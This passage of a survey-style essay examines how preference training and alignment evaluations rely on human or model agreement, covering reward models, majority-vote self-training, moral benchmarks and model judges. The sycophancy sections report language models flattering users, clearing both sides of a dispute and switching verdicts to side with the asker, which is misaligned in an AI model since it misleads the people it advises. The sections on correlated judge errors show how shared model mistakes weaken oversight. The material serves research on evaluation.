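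*IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging videos, creates its pairs through known changes, such as reusing frames or using a weaker video generator, so it doesn't need human preference labels. People scored between 84% and 100% on each kind of change. They beat the best reward model on every kind, though two of the differences were within the margin of error. On the two kinds that reused frames, the median reward model scored 40% and 48%, below or near chance. Disagreement between people can't explain errors that large, since people scored 93% and 100% on those two kinds.

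### Where raters differ

The most detailed evidence on divided raters comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They took 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and each of 500 pairs of responses. This gave them 31,250 ratings, enough to estimate what people preferred on average and how much they disagreed.

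They then compared the ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. On the 500 pairs, the best reward model's preferences correlated at 0.40 with people's average preferences, while the other five ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Scores based on how predictable each response was to ordinary language models did better than those five, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.46.

How well a reward model distinguishes good answers from bad ones seems to be a poor guide to how well it predicts people's preferences between acceptable ones. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which had the correlation of 0.05, averaged 76.7% on RewardBench 2, among the best results in that study.

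The correlations were lower still when Jiang and colleagues looked only at pairs that divided people. For the best reward model, the correlation fell from 0.40 to about 0.15 on the most disputed 60% of pairs, and to 0.21 on the 60% that raters considered most similar in quality. They conclude that reward models fit people's judgements less well when tastes differ.

Part of this drop would occur even if the reward models were equally accurate on all pairs. When people disagree or see little difference, their average preferences are all close to neutral, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. If the reward model's errors stayed the same size while the spread of people's averages halved, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.21. The low correlations on the full set of pairs are therefore stronger evidence of a poor fit than the drop is.

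A poor fit matters because errors in the rewards affect training the same way real preferences do. If people are evenly split but the reward model scores A higher by 0.405, training at b = 0.1 makes the language model choose A 98% of the time.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the study's separate claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers. They object that the study lacked a human comparison and misleadingly described the metaphors about time as forming two clusters. In their own sample of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over many less common images. Their criticism does not address the findings about reward models.

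### Alternatives to one reward for everybody

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They measured how much of the variation in value came from the answers rather than from hidden context. In one version of their method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share revealed that the data mixed two standards, although the reward model had no information about which raters used which.

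The predicted range can also make training more cautious. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13% with the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without that cautious rule, both versions did worse than the standard model.

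*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) extends the idea to opinions that fall into separate groups. On datasets with repeated human ratings, its reward model predicted several peaks more often when raters were more divided.

Developers still have to decide how to use such predictions. In the example where 40% of users gain 10 units from B, each answer leaves some users with nothing, so comparing the answers' worst outcomes does not favour B. The reward model also can't learn from votes alone that B's supporters gain ten times as much. Developers would have to ask people how much an answer matters to them and decide how far to trust the replies.

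Another approach is to choose the voting rule deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for combining people's choices, whether or not its designers intended one. A designer could, for example, require that an answer win if a majority prefers it to each alternative, which would select A in the three-answer example. The survey also notes that Dai and Fleisig object to the comparison with elections because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, and the answers it produces change during training.

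Developers could also try to train a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes replacing the usual penalty with one that makes the trained model's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. After a 60–40 vote for A, the model would give A 60% of the time. This preserves the minority's answer, but each user gets an answer at random, which may not be the one they prefer.

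Learning each user's preferences would address that problem, but a personalised system can still follow the same routine for everyone. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) examined a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask users about their preferences before helping them. For the same medical task, the system asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. The paper uses this as an example of what a more adaptive method needs to avoid.

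### The case for following the majority

A product that serves many people needs a default, and majority preference is a reasonable one when the developer knows nothing about the individual user. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A, and everyone gains equally from getting their preferred answer. If the model always gives A, it amplifies the majority's share of the vote, but 60% of people get what they want. If it matches the vote by giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, do.

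Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A vote limits each person's influence, so nobody gains more by claiming that an answer matters ten times as much to them.

This defence is weaker when the minority has much more at stake, as in the Pell Grant example. It is also weaker when the same people are in the minority on question after question, because most of the harm would then fall on them. And it applies only to single answers, since someone who asks for five story ideas probably doesn't want five versions of the most popular one.

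### Training on a model's own majority

Some researchers use agreement as a reward without asking people. *TTVS* (2026) describes the basic procedure. A language model answers the same question many times, and the software takes the most common answer as correct. Attempts that gave this answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. This is mode scoring, with the model's own answers as the reference group.

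Training on majority votes can work surprisingly well on questions with independent answer keys. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Their own method, which also considers the model's confidence and how similar the reasoning is across attempts, raised accuracy by 21.7 points. Neither method used the correct answers during training.

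These gains are possible because the correct answer can win the vote without a majority if the mistakes are scattered, which is also why a model could outdo the simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts. Training then makes the correct answer more frequent. But if most attempts make the same mistake, training rewards that mistake and could eliminate the correct answer.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from chance error in a small sample. More attempts make the vote more likely to find the model's most common answer, but they can't help if that answer is wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the correct answer may be in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, either because the model repeats the same mistake in many attempts or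 because valid solutions take several forms. In both cases, the vote discards information that could have improved the model.

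## What do alignment evaluations measure when agreement sets the grade?

Researchers also use agreement to grade finished models in alignment evaluations, which test whether an AI system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Values have no independent answer key that everyone accepts, so researchers often grade a model's answers by comparing them with people's answers or by asking people or other models to judge them.

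An example from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how many things such a grade could mean. Visitors to a park found no bins and left their bags of trash on a tree branch. One of them asked an online forum whether this was wrong. The forum's answer was yes, because visitors to a park without bins should take their trash home. GPT-4o said it was not wrong and praised the visitor's intention to clean up.

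A test based on this case could be about any of three things:

- **Prediction:** the model can tell what people would say about the trash.
- **Conduct:** the model applies the same judgement when it advises someone or carries out a task.
- **Correctness:** leaving the trash on the branch really was wrong.

GPT-4o may have been able to predict the forum's verdict but told the visitor something more pleasant. Another model could predict the verdict and repeat it to the visitor, yet be wrong because the forum was wrong.

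### Keeping only the questions people agree on

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. About 11,000 longer stories came from Reddit, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of the voters agreed.

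As on the MSCEIT, questions with wide agreement have a clear answer key but are easy. The average voter matched the label on at least 95% of these stories. In 2020 the best model scored 90.4% on everyday morality, which included short scenarios as well as the Reddit stories. On a harder set, chosen to contain fewer superficial clues, no model scored above 66%. Those models are long obsolete, but *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) still describes ETHICS as a common benchmark.

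A high score on ETHICS is good evidence that a model can predict most people's moral judgments, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task. It is weak evidence of how the model would act, because the model only labels a story and doesn't have to do anything that might disappoint someone. It is also evidence that the model's answers are morally correct, but only in clear cases, such as breaking into a building, where few people would question the majority.

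The filter removes the disputed cases, where people may most want advice. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 of these separately to test the uncertainty of models' predictions. Given one disputed story and one clear one, three models' predictions were less certain for the disputed one between 56% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Scruples* (2020), a collection of 32,000 real-life anecdotes, keeps the spread of people's judgements about each one. Unlike a single label, this kind of answer key can give a model credit for knowing that people are divided.

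Even a full count of votes can leave out how sure people are. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) gives an example from the same Reddit forum in which 54% of comments blamed the writer and 46% did not. Only 39% of the comments in the majority expressed certainty, compared with 90% of those in the minority. Of all the comments, 21% blamed the writer and expressed certainty, while 41% cleared the writer and expressed certainty, so an answer key based only on people who were sure would reverse the verdict.

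### From describing judgements to giving them

Delphi, a 2021 system, used crowd judgements to answer moral questions that users typed in. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training data contained 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets, including the everyday morality part of ETHICS. Delphi's developers called these judgements descriptive, meaning they record what people think.

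Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that a system that gives users moral verdicts can't be purely descriptive. Answering "It's wrong" amounts to telling the user not to do it, whatever the developers intended. The paper also objected to averaging moral judgements. In a famous contest, the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox, and a scale could confirm it. Moral questions have no equivalent of the scale, and majorities have supported slavery and discrimination.

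Their other criticisms concerned the data. Much of it came from Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. Where the source datasets described their annotators, most were white and lived in the United States. Some of the judgements weren't about morality. For example, Delphi said that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which is sound health advice.

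Some of Delphi's worst answers came instead from failing to predict people's judgements. Schuster and Kilov repeat an example in which Delphi called genocide wrong but accepted it "if it creates jobs", an answer hardly any annotator would have agreed with. A dataset of short, clear cases can't rule out such failures when a user adds an unexpected detail.

### Do people prefer a model's advice to an ethicist's?

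Other researchers show people a model's moral advice and ask how good it is. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The raters preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to how the evaluations were written.

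Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. *Scientific American* reported that 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. But GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. The researchers also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. Participants who saw one piece of advice at a time rated GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who compared them directly chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for members of the public, 51.3% for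 business students, and 55.5% for a small panel of academics and clergy. Only the public's preference was statistically distinguishable from an even split.

In a second experiment, with 642 people, participants favoured Appiah's advice in 53.2% of choices when they knew who had written each piece and in 46.3% when they didn't, even though removing the names can't have changed which advice was morally right.

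These studies measure approval, not prediction, conduct or correctness. A rater who calls advice "correct" is giving an opinion, which may depend on whose side the advice takes. In experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants gave higher quality ratings to answers that flattered them or agreed with them too readily. They also placed more trust in the model that gave those answers. Raters of The Ethicist's dilemmas had less reason to feel flattered, because the problems were someone else's.

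### Grading replies by a forum's verdict

ELEPHANT counts approval of the user as a possible fault. Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose top comment blamed the writer. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42% of cases, with a range from 18% to 65%.

The top comment is treated as the forum's verdict, but it doesn't show how divided the forum was. Some readers may also have judged the writer not at fault without wanting to flatter them. The 42% figure therefore combines sycophancy with ordinary disagreement, and perhaps with a failure to understand the forum's standards.

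On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this method counts warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT, although most failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation.

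A newer part of ELEPHANT depends less on the forum being right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 1,591 pairs of posts that tell the same story from opposite sides. The model may answer only that the writer is or isn't at fault, and it counts as sycophantic if it clears both writers. This tests whether the model's judgement changes with the person asking. The test is imperfect because some conflicts are nobody's fault and a retelling can change which facts seem important.

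Recent models still do badly on these pairs. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found sycophancy rates at or near zero on one older set of tests. But on a sample of ten prompts from ELEPHANT's pairs, three models told both sides they were not in the wrong 60% to 80% of the time, even with a prompting method meant to improve their ethical reasoning. With so few prompts, the exact rates are very uncertain.

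Comparing a model with itself gives the clearest separation of judgement from conduct. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgements of forum posts with their replies to the writers as users. In the replies, Llama 3.3 70B switched from blaming the writer to clearing them at a rate of 46.3%, GPT-5 at 40.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 27.7%, the lowest of the seven. Claude never switched in the other direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain its shifts. A test of independent judgement alone would have missed them.

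Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training, although that stage is an obvious possible cause because raters can reward flattery. They ran ELEPHANT on three open models after each stage of training. The average of four of its measures was 41% to 53% after basic text prediction, 74% to 84% after training on example answers, and 74% to 87% after the final stage. Across three sycophancy benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

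### Health answers and physicians' criteria

Medical evaluations can be better justified, because research on patients can support the experts' opinions. For *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries worked with OpenAI to write criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether a reply tells someone with dangerous symptoms to seek emergency care. A language model checks which criteria each reply meets. At the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 32%.

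The full HealthBench benchmark relies mainly on criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed were appropriate for the conversation.

Because HealthBench grades the advice itself, it tests conduct more directly than a multiple-choice exam does, though only in conversations prepared for the test. Some of its criteria test correctness more than others. Studies of patients can show that fast treatment saves lives after a stroke, but whether a reply should ask another question before giving advice may be more a matter of professional preference. A high total score doesn't show which kind of criterion a model met, or that patients who followed the advice got better.

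### What does a high score mean for everyone else?

Every consensus key records the views of particular people. ETHICS used English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave its everyday morality questions to annotators in India, the annotators' answers matched 93.9% of the labels. Some mismatches may be mistakes, but Hendrycks and colleagues take the result as a sign of some cultural disagreement.

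A difference of this size can matter more than it seems. Suppose the majorities in two countries give the same answer to 94 of 100 questions and opposite answers to the other six. A model that always follows the first country's majority scores 100 with that country's answer key and 94 with the second's, even though it is wrong by the second country's standards on every question where the two differ. Filtering for agreement makes such questions rare in the test, but users may ask about them often.

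Opinion surveys allow a broader comparison because they include questions that divide people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models represented some groups especially poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people.

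Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to many countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The model they tested answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably help. The 2026 study of everyday norms in 90 societies, described earlier, found similar problems in much newer models.

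A model can also share a population's average preference but show it far more strongly. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports how much each characteristic changed the probability of being spared. Obeying the law raised that probability by 0.4 in people's choices and by 0.8 in those of most models in the GPT-4o family. Given two otherwise similar groups, people would spare the law-abiding one about 70% of the time, and those models would spare it about 90% of the time.

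The effect of being a pedestrian instead of a passenger was above 0.5 for most of these models, compared with 0.1 for people. Youth had a smaller effect on the models' choices than on people's, at 0.2 compared with 0.5. A test that checked only whether the models favoured the same side as most people would have missed all these differences.

For someone outside the reference group, a high score mainly shows that the model can predict another group's judgements. It is useful evidence about their own group's judgements only if researchers have checked how closely that group agrees with the reference group, including on the questions that a filter would remove.

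### When other models are the judges

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models wrote a test, took it and judged the results. Each model expanded five short scenarios into detailed personal dilemmas, and every model then answered all 100. The models compared each answer with the one from a reference model, Qwen1.5-32B, and judged each pair in both orders.

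The council's ranking of nine models correlated at 0.92 with a ranking from 102 human participants. Rankings can match this closely even when individual judgements are unreliable, because averaging many weakly related judgements can produce a stable ranking. Human raters agreed with each other 51.9% of the time and with the council's majority 54.2% of the time. If these are plain percentages, both are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

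A stable ranking can still reflect a bias that the judges share. Qwen1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it benefited from comparison with a smaller model of the same family. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with answers averaging 115 words, although its predecessor had come fourth with answers averaging 228. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did. Leaving out those self-ratings changed the ranking little, but it doesn't remove preferences shared by many judges.

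Two studies from 2025 suggest that such overlap is widespread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues) found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

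Shared errors can turn a wrong answer into a consensus. Suppose nine judges answer questions with two options, and each is right 70% of the time. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, all nine have learned the same misconception, which affects a quarter of the questions. Each judge is right on 10% of those questions and 90% of the rest, which still averages 70%.

| | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
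|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 90% | 75% |
| At least eight of the nine judges agree | 20% | 77% |
| Share of those near-unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.2% | 25% |

A quarter of the second panel's near-unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with about one in 450 of the first panel's. The second panel still looks much more trustworthy, because its members agree far more often.

If the second panel's majority sets the answer key, a model that is always right scores 75%. A model with the same misconception, which gets every affected question wrong and all the others right, scores 99.9%. Removing the questions the judges disagree on won't help, because they mostly agree on the affected ones.

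### Simulated groups agree too much

Researchers also use models to simulate people who discuss a question before answering. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with 100 groups of people who had worked on the Wason task. In this task, people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to check a rule, and the correct answer doesn't depend on consensus. Shao created an agent for each person and gave it that person's original answer as a starting point. All the agents used the same DeepSeek model, either in ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons step by step.

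Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% ended with everyone giving the same answer. The simulated groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Restricting the comparison to these groups matters because about a fifth of the people overall never posted a message, while the agents almost always did.

Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", in case the model had memorised the famous answer. The reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12% with the original cards.

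Discussion explains little of the agreement in reasoning mode. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, the reasoning groups were still unanimous in 91% of cases, compared with 31% in chat mode. Copies of one model can reach the same conclusion separately, even when they start from different people's answers.

The study covers one task and mainly one model, though a check with a second model, Qwen3-14B, also showed more agreement than among people. Researchers who used such groups to set a consensus key, or to estimate how many people would keep a minority view, could seriously overstate how much people agree.

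### Does agreement make a moral judgement right?

Evaluations graded by agreement might still be justified in two ways. Agreement could be evidence that a moral judgement is correct, or it could be a fair way to settle what AI systems should do when people disagree about what is correct.

Schuster and Kilov reject the first justification for controversial questions. They consider an argument, based on Condorcet's theorem, that if people are usually right about easy moral cases, a model trained on their judgements might be right about harder ones too. Similarly, a face recognition system trained on clear, correctly labelled photographs can learn to identify the same people in blurred ones.

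Researchers can check who is in a blurred photograph, but they have no comparable way to check a disputed moral judgement. The crowd may also share a bias. Suppose most people think a self-driving car should endanger the old to protect the young, partly because their culture undervalues old people. More training data would then teach a model the bias more accurately. Schuster and Kilov claim only that someone could reasonably think the majority's view is wrong, and that the crowd's agreement gives such a person no good reason to defer.

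The argument is weaker for uncontroversial cases. When people with different outlooks and interests independently condemn the same act, their agreement is some evidence that the act is wrong, so a model that approves of it deserves a low grade. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, can accept this, and so can people who think morality consists of shared standards.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel defends a version of the second justification in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that designers should look for principles, such as basic human rights, that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. He thinks they should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even if they found it, they couldn't convince everyone and would be imposing their values on others.

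One way to look for such principles is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* points out that the public can examine principles more easily than a large dataset of individual choices.

On this view, agreement matters even if it doesn't show what is morally true, much as an election can give the losers a reason to accept the result without proving them wrong. But the agreement has to come from a fair process, and Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing fails here too. In a referendum on whether past drug use should affect a patient's place on a transplant list, voters can debate the proposal and know what their votes will do. Crowdworkers who label individual cases don't know what rule a model will learn from them.

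The same objection applies to most of the evaluations described here. Reddit users do argue, but they argue about one person's behaviour, and they never agreed to set standards for chatbots. The models on a council don't represent anyone. Gabriel's argument therefore supports public agreement as a goal, but it doesn't show that these answer keys achieve it.

Some of Schuster and Kilov's requirements may be too strict. They suggest that a procedure lacks legitimacy based on consent if even one affected person has no good reason to accept it. Few real institutions could be sure of meeting that standard. A public process could be much fairer than today's datasets without satisfying everyone.

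Gabriel acknowledges a difficulty with his own approach, which is that people may all endorse "fairness" but mean different things by it. To grade a model, researchers have to turn such a principle into verdicts on particular cases, and the disagreement hidden by the general wording can reappear.

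## How can a test tell knowledge from conformity?

One way to check a test is to imagine a respondent who always gives the most common answer and knows nothing else about the subject. If that respondent would get the top score, a high score can't show whether someone understands the subject or only knows what people usually say. Researchers have proposed fairer comparisons with people, different answer keys and different scoring rules, but only some of these changes would stop the most common answer from scoring highest.

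### Fairer comparisons with people

A leave-one-out comparison removes the credit people get for agreeing with themselves. For the photographed face, this slightly lowers the viewers' average score but doesn't lower the score of a model that gives the typical answer, "sad", so the model's lead over the average viewer grows.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a formal test on this comparison. They wanted to know when researchers can justify using a model in place of human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

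1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, measure how well the model's answer agrees with the remaining annotators' answers, and do the same for the annotator who was set aside.
3. Find the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
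5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Accept the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Given enough items, it could still win against an expert if it did at least as well as the expert on 75% of them and the expert did at least as well as the model on 85%.

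A respondent who always gives the most common answer passes easily. Suppose the viewers label 50 faces that all divide them in the same proportions, and each viewer gives the most common answer to 60% of the faces. A model that always gives that answer does at least as well as any viewer on every face, while each viewer does at least as well as the model on only 60% of them. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that the ideal judge under their test predicts the majority vote for labels and the mean for ratings.

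That makes sense if the aim is to replace an annotator whose label would have gone into a majority vote. The results still show where models fall short of ordinary annotators. In a dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models did well at judging whether a reply was sensitive, but they all failed on four of the ten aspects. Calderon and colleagues note the models often struggled where the task called for more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

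Their test requires the same annotators to label every item, which many datasets don't offer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human answers for each item, swaps one answer for the model's, and checks whether disagreement within the panel rises, allowing an increase of at most 10% by default. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method.

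Giving the typical answer also raises a model's score on this test. Before any correction for chance, two random viewers of the photographed face agree 42.5% of the time. If a model that says "sad" replaces one member of a panel of three, average agreement between pairs rises to about 54%. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately within each group when that matters.

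### One person or a panel?

The human score in a comparison also depends on whether researchers pool people's answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines claims that language systems had overtaken people on popular benchmarks. For the reading test SQuAD1.1, people marked the words in a passage that answered a question. Its makers measured human performance by scoring one person's answer against the other people's answers. The best system later beat this score by 8.3 percentage points, but Declerck and colleagues think the method probably underestimated people.

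Other benchmarks measured human performance by the majority answer of several people, which can raise the human score substantially. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% would then be "superhuman" compared with any one of them but not with their majority.

A model that gives the typical answer loses its advantage when it is compared with a separate panel's majority. On the test with 40 faces, the majority of a large second group would choose "sad" every time and score 40, so a model that always answers "sad" could only tie. But both would get full marks whether or not the people in the photographs were sad.

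Declerck and colleagues found other reasons to distrust the human scores. On one set of yes-or-no questions, people answered a sample of 100, about 3% of the test, while the systems answered all of it. Another task paid people $3.60 an hour, which may have discouraged careful work.

### Counting the people who disagree

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, score a model's answer against each annotator's own opinion instead of one majority label. They first try to remove careless mistakes, so that the model doesn't lose credit because someone clicked the wrong button.

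To estimate how often a person's answer differs from their usual opinion, the researchers use cases where someone labelled the same item twice. If an answer differs with probability p, two answers from the same person to a yes-or-no question will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In one group of closely disputed comments from a large online collection, people changed their answers about 29% of the time, so p is about 18%. Under the researchers' formula, an observed vote of 60% to 40% then becomes an estimated split of about 65% to 35% in people's stable opinions.

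The correction sharply lowered the score of a model that detects toxic comments. Gordon and colleagues measured its performance by the ROC AUC, the chance that the model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 after the correction. A hypothetical model that always gave the majority label fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.734. On the task of choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence, where people mostly agreed, such a model still matched 99.7% of opinions.

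The corrected score is a better guide to how many people will accept a model's decisions. But the majority label is still the best single answer, because fewer people would agree with any other label. A respondent who always gives the majority label therefore still ranks first, though no longer with a perfect score.

### The surprisingly popular answer

An answer key can improve on the majority's answer only if it can differ from it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to build such a key using only people's responses. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The keyed answer is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

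One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this usually also know that many others don't.

To see how the rule works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 60% say yes given that it isn't. Respondents know these two percentages but not which situation they are in, and at first they consider both equally likely. Each person's own impression then counts as evidence:

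- Someone inclined to say yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. This person predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, of people will say yes.
- Someone inclined to say no puts the chance at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predicts that 66% of people will say yes.

Since 60% of respondents are in the first group and 40% are in the second, the average prediction is about 73% yes and 27% no. The actual vote is 60% yes and 40% no. "No" is more popular than predicted, so it becomes the keyed answer.

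Asking people how confident they are is not a reliable substitute. In the data, people who said yes were about as confident as people who said no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions with independent answer keys. The questions included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that doctors had biopsied, and the market prices of artworks. The rule made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. If a majority vote got 30 out of 100 questions wrong, a 21.3% reduction in errors would still leave about 24 wrong.

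The artworks show how a panel of professionals can share a bias. Most art is cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a work sensibly guesses a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance of doing so. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

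A test maker could use the same rule for fake smiles. If 90% of viewers call a smile happy but people expected 97% to do so, "fake" is the surprisingly popular answer. A respondent who always gives the typical answer would get that item wrong. When there are more than two options, several answers may be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a more complicated formula.

### When the rule fails

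The rule can only recover knowledge that some respondents have. If the person in the photograph hid the feeling so well that nobody noticed it, or if the evidence misled everyone, the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong too.

The method also depends on people having some idea of what others think. The economist Aurelien Baillon, quoted in a 2017 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, points out that respondents who can't predict others may guess at random between two options. The average prediction is then about 50%, and any answer with more than half the votes counts as surprisingly popular. This may explain the weaker results on general knowledge, where average predictions were between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions.

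In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to future events. Students predicted American football games, online workers predicted the 2018 US elections, and a group of mostly fans predicted basketball games. The researchers also compared the groups with FiveThirtyEight, a statistical forecasting website.

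| Respondents | Average person | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 52.8% | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, all workers | 60.8% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 67.0% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, all respondents | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

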